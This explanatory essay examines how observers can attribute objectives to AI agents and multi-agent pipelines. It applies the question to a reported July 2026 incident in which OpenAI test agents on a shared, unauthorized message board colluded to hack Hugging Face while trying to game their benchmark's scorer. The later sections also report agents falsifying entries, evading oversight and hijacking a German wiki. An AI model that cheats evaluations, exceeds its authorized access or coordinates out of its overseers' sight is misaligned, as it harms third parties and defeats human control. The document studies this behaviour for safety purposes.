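
Beating a random guess is easy, so the observer also needs better comparisons, such as predictions from past frequencies. Someone who had no theory of the pipeline's goals and had only counted quick patches would also have predicted 0.8, and would have scored the same as the objective in both conditions. The objective improves on counting only if it predicts how the frequencies will change.

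An attributed objective can also be compared with a model of each component. Suppose the observer tries the new critic on stored patches and finds that it rejects every quick patch to billing code and accepts the rest. The observer can then predict well-tested patches for billing requests, say three-eighths of the total, and keep the old probability of 0.8 for the others.

| Basis of the prediction | Average loss, old critic | Average loss, new critic |
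|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Past frequencies | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| "Prefers quick patches" | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Model of each component | 0.50 | 0.31 |

A different objective, "install the quickest patch that the critic accepts", would have predicted the pipeline's behavior as well as the component model did, given the same information about the critic. This objective treats the critic as part of the pipeline's surroundings, so it still applies when the critic changes. If the observer counts the critic as part of the pipeline, replacing the critic creates a different system, and the old objective may have been correct for the original system.

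A component model takes more work than a single objective. If the model calls the real language models, it needs nearly as much computation as running the pipeline, so an objective that comes close to its accuracy is still useful. Reading the design may take less computation. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that people could predict a system's likely type of failure from its specification alone. In one of its cases, the later stages of a sequence gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence.

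All these comparisons assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that good behavior becomes weaker evidence as models grow more capable, because a model with other goals may behave well to avoid being modified. The new runs should therefore look like ordinary work.

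### Goals that agree until conditions change

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization, in which training leaves a system with an unintended goal, uses CoinRun, a simple video game where a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end and was the only source of reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still played skillfully but often ran to the end of the level without collecting it.

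An observer who had seen only the training levels could have attributed "get the coin" to these agents without making a wrong prediction. "Reach the right-hand end" fitted those levels equally well and better predicted what the agents did in the new ones.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes another case, in which agents learned to open chests with keys in levels that had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, they collected all the keys, although they could use only half of them. The agents now pursued keys for their own sake, rather than as a means of opening chests as in training.

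More varied training reduces the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere. But more variety may not be enough if the intended and wrong goals still rarely differ in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy with the wrong goal can then be close to optimal, because it loses little reward on average. It also proves that training to minimize the largest shortfall in reward, rather than to maximize average reward, is robust to this problem.

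Rare exceptions are more useful to an observer than to a training algorithm. Suppose a test was wrong in 4 of 200 logged runs, and each time the maintenance pipeline passed the tests instead of repairing the fault. If the goals "pass the tests" and "repair the fault" each give their favored patch a probability of 0.9, every such run multiplies the odds for "pass the tests" by 9, and the four together multiply them by 6,561. The other 196 runs don't change the odds because both goals favor the same patch. The four runs are weaker evidence if they all involved the same test, so the observer should create a variety of such cases rather than collect more ordinary logs.

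*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in over 100 different ways and tested each in more than 250 new environments to see whether their behavior could be predicted from their training. This is much broader evidence than one video game provides, but it concerns reinforcement-learning agents rather than pipelines of language models.

### Would the system act differently if the consequences changed?

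A goal helps predict behavior under new conditions only if the system responds to those conditions. *Discovering Agents* defines an agent by this criterion, as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse on ice, between two squares. The mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls to 0.1, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that knows this and wants the cheese will switch. Someone who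 had recorded only that the mouse goes right would not predict the switch.

They also separate goals from means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, the mouse valued its position only as a way of getting cheese.

The mouse can adapt only if it knows that its actions now have different consequences. A policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen usually can't adapt, so by this definition the agent is the training process, which would have produced a different policy if the consequences had been different during training. A language model's weights are frozen too, but a component that uses the model may still adapt if its prompt describes the new consequences.

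To try this on the maintenance pipeline, suppose a nightly job now restores the date-reading code to its old version, so a correction to the leap-year rule lasts only if it goes into a different file. The observer can tell one part at a time about the nightly job and its effect while keeping the other parts' behavior fixed.

| Part | Sign that it adapts |
|---|---|
| Planner | It plans the correction in the other file |
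| Executor | It departs from the old plan to make a correction that lasts |
| Critic | It rejects a patch to the date-reading code even though all tests pass |
| Controlling program | None, since it reads no such news and still stops after three rejections |
| Whole pipeline | It installs a lasting correction when the operator's request contains the news |

Testing the components separately doesn't replace testing the whole pipeline. The pipeline can adapt even if only the planner does, as long as the executor follows the plan and the critic accepts the result. It can also fail to adapt even though every component would have, for instance if the program drops the news from its messages.

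Kenton and colleagues find a similar difference in the actor-critic method. If the critic's advice is fixed, the actor doesn't respond to a change in how its actions affect the world, but the critic does. Their procedure finds two agents when the model includes the critic's advice as a variable, though a coarser model with a single agent is also accurate. When two agents share a utility function, the procedure wrongly labels them as one agent. That error would matter little to someone who only wants to predict which patch the pipeline installs.

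MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition depends on which variables count as mechanisms, meaning the rules that link actions to consequences. Someone can write the same causal model with or without separate variables for these rules, and the procedure finds an agent in one version but not the other. An operator can partly avoid this problem by listing what they can change, such as tests, prompts and limits. The procedure's guarantee also assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, which is too much to expect of a language model.

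### Effort in a larger task

A component may be able to do something and still not do it when the task calls for it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random).

R_actual is the model's average score on a task, and R_random is the score from acting at random. R_capable is an estimate of the score the model would get if it made full use of the abilities it shows on separate subtasks.

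In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. If it has four blocks to choose from, a random pair measures 15 cm on average and the tallest pair 17 cm. The model's score is its improvement over random choice divided by the improvement its measuring skill would allow. If that skill would let it average 16.8 cm but its towers average 16.2 cm, it scores 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A model with poor measuring skill can still score 1 if it does as well as that skill allows.

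Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks. Each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so it helped to measure a block several times. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task, and longer contexts didn't explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, then measured each one only once.

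Testing components in isolation could therefore make a component model's predictions too optimistic. The problem may be smaller in a pipeline, where each component has a narrow job like one of these subtasks. The experiment didn't test this, because each model did all the steps itself. It also measured only goals given in the prompt, so a trained tendency to finish quickly could have competed with them.

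The ranking of the models carried over between tasks better than their performance did. The order was roughly the same on all four main tasks, and it mostly matched how persistently the models rebuilt a fallen tower. An operator could use such a ranking to choose a model for a new task, but not to predict what the model would do on it. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their individual scores are weak evidence about current models.

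### Random and systematic errors

If a pipeline's failures all go the same way, such as skipping customer records, a different objective may explain them. If every failure is different, no objective will. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the mix by running models on the same question at least 30 times and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

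Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error.

For coding tasks, error-incoherence was calculated from which tests each attempt passed. If there are two tests, a model that always passes one and always fails the other has an error-incoherence of 0, because it fails the same test every time. A model that passes each test half the time has the same average score but an error-incoherence of 0.5.

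Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Across multiple-choice, coding and safety questions, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent even though their average scores were similar, so difficulty can't fully explain the pattern.

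The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Incoherent errors count against adding a second, unintended goal to explain the failures, but not against attributing the intended one. A pipeline that repairs the fault in 98% of runs and fails at random in the rest has highly incoherent errors, yet "repair the fault" predicts its behavior very well. The tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believed the models' training objectives suited them. They warn that bias could dominate if developers reward the wrong thing. The score for passing tests in the leap-year example is a reward of that kind.

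Combining attempts can make a system more predictable. Averaging E attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, averaging three attempts lowers error-incoherence from 75% to 50%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the pattern with o4-mini for groups of up to 32 attempts. The maintenance pipeline tries patches on a copy of the code, so a critic that sends bad ones back might have a similar effect. But a critic that always makes the same mistake will add bias.

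### Goals that drift during a run

A model can also move away from its instructions over a long run, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured this over more than 100,000 tokens of context, in agents that faced competing goals or had already spent time on another goal as a means to the instructed one. All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period while under pressure to change goals, but some drifted much more than others.

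Newer models keep to an assigned goal better in some situations. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), models traded stocks in a simulation with the goal of maximizing a fictional hedge fund's profits. Most kept to that goal under direct pressure, but they often drifted when given the record of a weaker agent that had already done so. A model's ability to follow the right instruction when several conflicted was a poor predictor of whether it would resist drifting.

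The maintenance pipeline's components start afresh on every call, so drift can carry over only through the messages. If the operator replaces a weak planner with a stronger one but keeps the record of earlier rounds, the new planner may continue the old one's drift. Sending it only the original request and the current code would probably reduce this risk. A change in how much each component influences the system's behavior could look the same from outside, so the observer should test the planner separately before concluding that its goal has changed.

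### Failures that no goal explains

Some failures come from the way the components work together. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts failures into three main categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of over 200 records, 41.77% of failures were specification problems, 36.94% were misalignment between components and 21.30% were checking problems. The shares may differ in the larger set of 1,642 records. They are shares of failures rather than of runs, so they can't show how often an attributed objective would lead to a wrong prediction.

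Many of these failures are easier to predict from the system's design than from a goal attributed to it. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system in which a language model must first list the agents to recruit in a fixed format. With a small Qwen model, formatting problems caused 57.44% of the failures on a set of math problems and 52.89% on a general knowledge test. A quick test of whether the model could follow the format would have helped predict these failures, while attributing to the system the goal of solving the problem did not.

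A list of failures from one kind of system may not apply to another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems behind MAST share a workspace and an orchestrator. When each agent keeps its own private context, some of MAST's failures, such as a lost conversation history, no longer arise in the same form, and new ones appear, such as an agent having a useful ability that the others never discover.

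Failures can also arise when an agent's plan doesn't suit its goal or its actions don't follow its plan. An agent can follow a bad plan faithfully, or ignore its plan and still succeed. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used separate language-model judges to assess goal achievement, plan quality and adherence to the plan, among other things. On 59 records from a research system with a manager and a search component, the judges found 267 of the 281 errors that human experts had marked, and correctly located 241. A single general judge found at most 154.

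The judges found these errors after the runs finished, and their scores agreed with human ones only 73.1% of the time on average. Most of the researchers also work at Snowflake, which makes one of the agents they tested. Even so, their distinctions can help with prediction. If the maintenance pipeline's executor followed the plan in nearly all earlier runs, the observer can predict a new patch from its plan. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* lists a rate of 13.2% for actions that contradict the agent's stated reasoning, so it is worth checking first whether the executor did follow its plans.

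### Replacing one component at a time

The effect of a new component can depend on the other components. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, built a system with components for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Starting with the small model Llama3-8B in every role, they put another model into each of the 16 possible combinations of roles. They did this for nine models and over 1,500 tasks in seven domains. These are some of the success rates on algebra problems when the new model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

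| Other components that use Claude | Llama planner | Claude planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 18.4% |
| Reasoning | 38.0% | 42.0% |
| Action | 58.8% | 63.2% |
| Reasoning and action | 69.6% | 78.0% |

Someone who tested the new planner only with the old components would have rejected it. The drop in the first row is 8 of the 250 problems, which could be chance, while the gain in the last row is 21.

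Adding up the effects of replacing single components gives only a rough prediction of the effect of replacing several together. Replacing only the planner lowered the success rate by 3.2 points, while replacing only the reasoning component raised it by 16.4 and replacing only the action component raised it by 37.2. Adding these effects predicts a success rate of 72.0% with all three replaced, but the actual rate was 78.0%. With only the reasoning and action components replaced, the predicted rate is 75.2%, and the actual rate was 69.6%.

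Again, the rankings of contributions carried over better than their sizes. In tasks where robots cooperate, Yang and colleagues replaced Llama with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the starting model. The sizes changed, but in about 85% of comparisons between two models, the same model still contributed more to a given role.

These experiments measured success, which can change while the system's objective stays the same, because a better planner might pursue the same goal more skillfully. To learn whether replacing the planner changes the objective, an observer would have to record which patches the pipeline chooses when goals conflict, for several combinations of components. With two versions of each component, four components have only 16 possible combinations, but ten have 1,024.

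### Conditions that favor or defeat prediction

Of the conditions that should help an attributed objective predict behavior in new situations, feedback on final results has the best support. The CoinRun experiments measured its value for single agents. When the coin's position varied, only agents that went for the coin kept getting the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues' proof about the actor-critic method also relies on such feedback. A language-model pipeline should also become easier to predict if its critic learned each morning whether the import had run, but this is an inference.

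The argument that shared goals make a pipeline predictable is mathematical, and none of these experiments tested it on a real pipeline with new tasks. Stable weights have some empirical support, since the household studies found spending patterns that fit shifting weights better than a single fixed objective. Applying that finding to pipelines is also an inference, but it suggests keeping the stopping rule and the order of messages fixed while the operator relies on the attributed objective.

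Researchers have measured several conditions that make an attributed objective less reliable for predicting behavior, mostly in single models or simple games. These include new situations where goals that used to lead to the same behavior now lead to different behavior, long sequences of actions, and records inherited from an agent that has drifted. In whole systems, researchers have measured formatting failures and how a new component's effect depends on the other components. A new component could plausibly also change the system's objective, but this is still an inference.

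None of these studies inferred an objective for a whole language-model pipeline and then used it to predict runs with a different critic. An operator with a copy of the code could do this test in a few dozen runs, and should repeat it after every major change to a component.

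## What were the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face trying to do?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Each agent was a separate run of a language model with its own tools and task. Nobody had designed the agents as a pipeline, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other. OpenAI has since written of dangerous actions "that no human directed", so no operator's instruction explains the attack. Observers have attributed several different objectives to the agents, and the agents left enough records to compare these proposed objectives.

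The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity test tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to get a hidden piece of data called the flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, so many agents had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board that OpenAI hadn't authorized.

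### What the investigators had to work with

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's actions and chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do.

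Nobody could read all of this in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, search the transcripts and label the agents' reasons. These are the labels for 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new participants:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
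| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program in the agent's task | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

An agent could have several labels, and at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the most common ones. When the labeling model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked information about the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

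GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent ran the rest. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they can't rule out that it misled them. Their data leave out a little under 10% of the agents' activity on the board, and about 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified in small tests. They couldn't query the internal model, which OpenAI says it has deactivated. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13.

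The percentages are therefore rough. The order of events is more certain, because Wijk and colleagues could usually match a message to the agent that wrote it. In a random sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them.

### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

According to most early accounts, the agents wanted the answers to the ExploitGym benchmark. Willison (2026) wrote on July 22 that the model had broken in to cheat on the test "by stealing the answers". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reported that the models had read ExploitGym's answer key. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* quotes OpenAI's description of the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which calls the whole intrusion an attempt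 to cheat the evaluation. Hugging Face inferred that the agent expected to find the benchmark's models, datasets and reference solutions there.

The agents probably didn't mainly want answers, because they kept looking after they had them. Within hours of setting up the board on July 8, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks, but the attack on Hugging Face didn't begin in earnest until July 11. Some agents even warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, which agents trying to steal answers would not have done.

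They gave this warning because they thought the scorer would read each transcript and fail any agent that had seen its flag before obtaining it in the intended way. They called such an agent "poisoned". They still needed a way to make the scorer accept a flag they already knew. Wijk and colleagues therefore conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face and learn this from them, but to an outsider that search would look much like a search for answers.

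This attribution doesn't fit every agent equally well. One important coordinator also hoped that Hugging Face's servers were connected to the ones running the agents' task programs, although it thought this unlikely. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. Another agent, which led much of the attack, had no definite plan. It reasoned that other agents' records might contain something new and that it had enough budget left to help others.

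Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) suggested more broadly that agents may aggressively pursue their assigned objectives, even by finding unintended ways to get information they need. This explanation covers both motives, but it predicts less because it doesn't specify which information the agents would look for.

### A false belief about the scorer

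OpenAI hadn't set up the check that the agents feared. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flag it had worked out.

An objective predicts behavior only together with beliefs, as Dennett's account requires. Suppose the agents' objective was to get a passing score. If they had known how the scorer worked, they would have submitted their flags by July 9 and never attacked Hugging Face. But the same objective predicts days of research into the scorer if they wrongly thought it checked how they got the flag.

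The agents did this because they had been told in their instructions that other approaches would fail, and because they took the ExploitGym paper to mean that a scorer would read their transcripts. An observer who knew OpenAI's real setup, but not what the agents had read, would have attributed the right objective to them but mispredicted their behavior.

An observer could also make the opposite mistake, and conclude from the agents' actions alone that they fully understood the scorer but wanted to control it for its own sake. That explanation would predict the same attack, but the chains of thought make it less likely, because the agents kept discussing the supposed check as an obstacle to passing.

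Researchers could get stronger evidence by convincing some agents, in a sealed test, that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted to pass should then submit the flag and stop, while agents that wanted to control the scorer should carry on. The result would matter to OpenAI because correcting the agents' belief about the scorer would have prevented the attack only if they wanted to pass.

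The agents' final submissions could have provided similar evidence. An agent with an impossible task and almost no budget left has little to lose by submitting the flag it knows, even if it expects the submission to fail. But many runs ended at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside the agents stopped them. Wijk and colleagues also didn't examine the final submissions closely.

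### Whose score were they trying to raise?

Even if the agents wanted passing scores, it is unclear whether each agent cared only about its own score or the group was trying to get as many passes as possible.

Many agents shared discoveries that brought them no clear benefit. Some ran experiments that could crash their own run or make their task impossible to finish, so that others would learn something. Wijk and colleagues saw few explicit trades and noticed no free-riding. An agent that cared only about its own score would instead help others when it expected something in return, and otherwise let them do the work.

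These sacrifices are weaker evidence of concern for others than they seem. Suppose an agent has a probability p of passing if it refuses an experiment and no chance if it accepts, and expects the experiment to lead to g extra passes among the other agents. If it gives each of those passes a weight w relative to its own, it will accept when

w × g > p.

This is a version of Villin and Dimitrakakis's model of altruism, with w in place of λ/(n − 1). An agent that thinks it is poisoned might put p, its chance of passing, at 0.01. If g is 5, it will accept as long as w is above 0.002. With the same g, an agent with an even chance of passing will accept only if w is above 0.1.

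Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little budget left and told at least one reluctant agent that it had no score to lose. Another agent still had a large budget but agreed to end its run early, reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". The sacrifices therefore suggest that w was above zero for some agents, but w could have been tiny.

If every agent were trying to maximize the group's passes, w would be 1. Some agents clearly gave more weight to their own score. The agent that first proposed a series of experiments on the scorer prepared one itself, then called it off minutes before submitting, estimating the possible benefit at under 5% and the risk to its task at perhaps over 20%. A different agent promised to sacrifice its run, then tried to delay by two hours, and agreed only after another agent pressed it to keep its word. An agent that valued hundreds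 of other passes as highly as its own would hardly have hesitated.

An objective that gives most weight to the agent's own score and a little to everyone else's fits these cases better than either extreme. But it can fit almost any case unless the observer fixes the weight w before looking at new choices.

Neither kind of score explains why some agents held back. One agent asked the board whether it should email a real researcher to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed, although both were already involved in hacking. At least one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face because it judged the activity malicious. An observer could add an ethical limit to the objective, but only a weak one, because many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and this rarely changed what they did. Between three and six agents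 considered alerting a human, but none did.

### Persistence and helping as habits

The agents may also have had a habit of persisting and helping other agents, regardless of the score. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they treated requests from other agents as instructions. Such a habit would also explain why agents often joined projects without asking what they stood to gain, and often kept exploring when they had no clear plan.

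It also predicts that agents would contact each other during other tasks. OpenAI's technical report dates unexpected communication between agents to May, two months before the attack. That counts against explaining their cooperation only by their beliefs about ExploitGym's scorer.

The labels give less support for the habit, since only 21 of the 100 agents were labeled as having "helping peers" as a reason for joining. But a habit can affect what a model does without appearing in its chain of thought. The bigger problem is that saying the agents persisted because they are persistent explains no more than saying the lectern stays put because it wants to, unless the habit also predicts how the same models behave elsewhere.

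### One group objective or many similar agents?

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. Agents deciding separately could produce this result, as could a single group decision. If each agent had a 90% chance of joining when it read the news, about 480 would have joined without any group objective. Most were copies of the same model reading the same messages, so their choices aren't 533 independent pieces of evidence.

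These agents were also unrepresentative. Most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never appeared on the board, and those that did were often already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show how often the model would join such an attack in general.

A group trying to maximize passes should divide its work sensibly, and the agents partly did. They took on specialized roles in the attack, and the coordinator that hoped to find the task programs at Hugging Face had earlier warned about duplicated effort. But participation rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of one agent's breakthrough. This may have been a good use of hundreds of agents, or similar agents may all have been drawn to the same news.

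That coordinator issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on July 9 to 5% on July 11, and other agents did more to coordinate the attack itself. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it. This is a lot of influence for one agent among hundreds, but not enough to justify treating its objective as the group's.

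Activity dropped sharply after the attack's main coordinators stopped running early on July 12. Many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, and the attack had found little useful information about the scorer. Either of these could explain the drop, so it doesn't establish that the group couldn't pursue its objective without the coordinators.

The agents also clashed. They developed rules for putting work on hold and vetoing plans, but some agents ignored the holds, and one waited only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. Another found that someone had changed its work and suspected a reckless or malicious agent. These disputes were about shared tools and timing, so they could easily arise among agents that had the same objective but different information. However, they are evidence against describing the group as one agent with one set of beliefs.

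The agent that refused to join doesn't settle the question either, because a group can have a goal that one member rejects. Among hundreds of similar agents whose outputs are partly random, a few would probably refuse.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board achieved things that a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. If so, the group was more capable than its members, but that doesn't show the group had a separate goal. Similar dispositions and shared messages can explain the main findings, so a group objective is worth adding to the explanation only if it predicts something they don't.

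### What experiment would tell?

Researchers could run a new group of agents on harmless tasks in a sealed environment. Since OpenAI has deactivated the internal model, they would have to use a different one, and the results might not fully apply to the original agents. Some changes to the setup should separate the attributions:

| Change | If each agent wants its own pass | If the agents want the most passes overall | If the agents have a habit of persisting and helping |
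|---|---|---|---|
| Tell an agent that it has already passed and may stop | It stops | It helps while others can still pass | It keeps helping even when this achieves nothing |
| Tell one agent that the scorer checks only the flag | It submits its flag | It tells the others first | It may tell the others, but also keeps studying the scorer |
| Offer a small risk to one agent's score for a large gain to others | It refuses | It accepts | It accepts if another agent asks |

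Researchers could test whether the copies' shared dispositions were responsible by replacing half of the copies with a different company's model, given the same instructions and access to the same board. If the original model's dispositions mattered most, the two models should join projects at very different rates. Similar rates would suggest that the messages and assignments mattered more, or that both models had similar dispositions. Researchers could start by comparing the two OpenAI models in the existing transcripts, but those models may have had similar training.

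Ascribing an objective to the group would require a further test. Researchers could show recorded board messages to single agents and use the responses to model how one agent behaves. They could then predict what a new group will do, once by simulating many such agents and once by assuming that the group maximizes passes. Suppose every agent working on a useful project stops, and nobody posts a request for replacements. If other agents regularly take over the project when the simulation predicts that they won't, then assuming a group objective gave a correct prediction that modeling the individual agents did not.

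### The agents on a public wiki

A separate group of agents provides an unplanned comparison. The report on collusion.wiki describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, most of them on a German-language wiki that people had almost stopped using. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website* names Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd among the researchers who found them. OpenAI told Reuters the activity wasn't related to Hugging Face, and the researchers also believe the two groups were distinct.

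These agents had to look up facts on the web, usually in five timed rounds. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and, after a long break, only about a minute for a later one. Many agents received questions that others had already answered. They asked each other for answers, pooled their results and were very keen to learn the next questions, which would give them more time to prepare. They made around 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. According to Willison, activity stopped on June 22, apart from a brief return in early July.

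"Get the answers" therefore predicts much of what the wiki agents did, but it didn't predict what the agents at Hugging Face did. "Learn how the scorer works" explained the attack but would have predicted the wiki agents' behavior poorly. A broader objective fits both groups: do well on the assigned test, and share what might help others do the same. To predict what the agents will share, we also have to know what they think a good score requires. On the wiki, a fast and correct answer was probably enough. The ExploitGym agents thought they also needed to show that they had obtained the answer properly.

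This only modestly supports the broader objective, because nobody inferred that objective from the wiki and then used it to predict how the ExploitGym agents would behave. The groups may also have run on similar models. The wiki researchers had only the agents' posts, not their chains of thought, so they couldn't tell whether an agent shared an answer to help others, to get something in return or out of habit.

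Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds are small, and much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. If such cases turn out to be common, an observer could reasonably predict that agents able to leave each other messages will share results, even on an unfamiliar task. Predicting whether they will go on to attack another company would still require knowing how they believe the task is scored.
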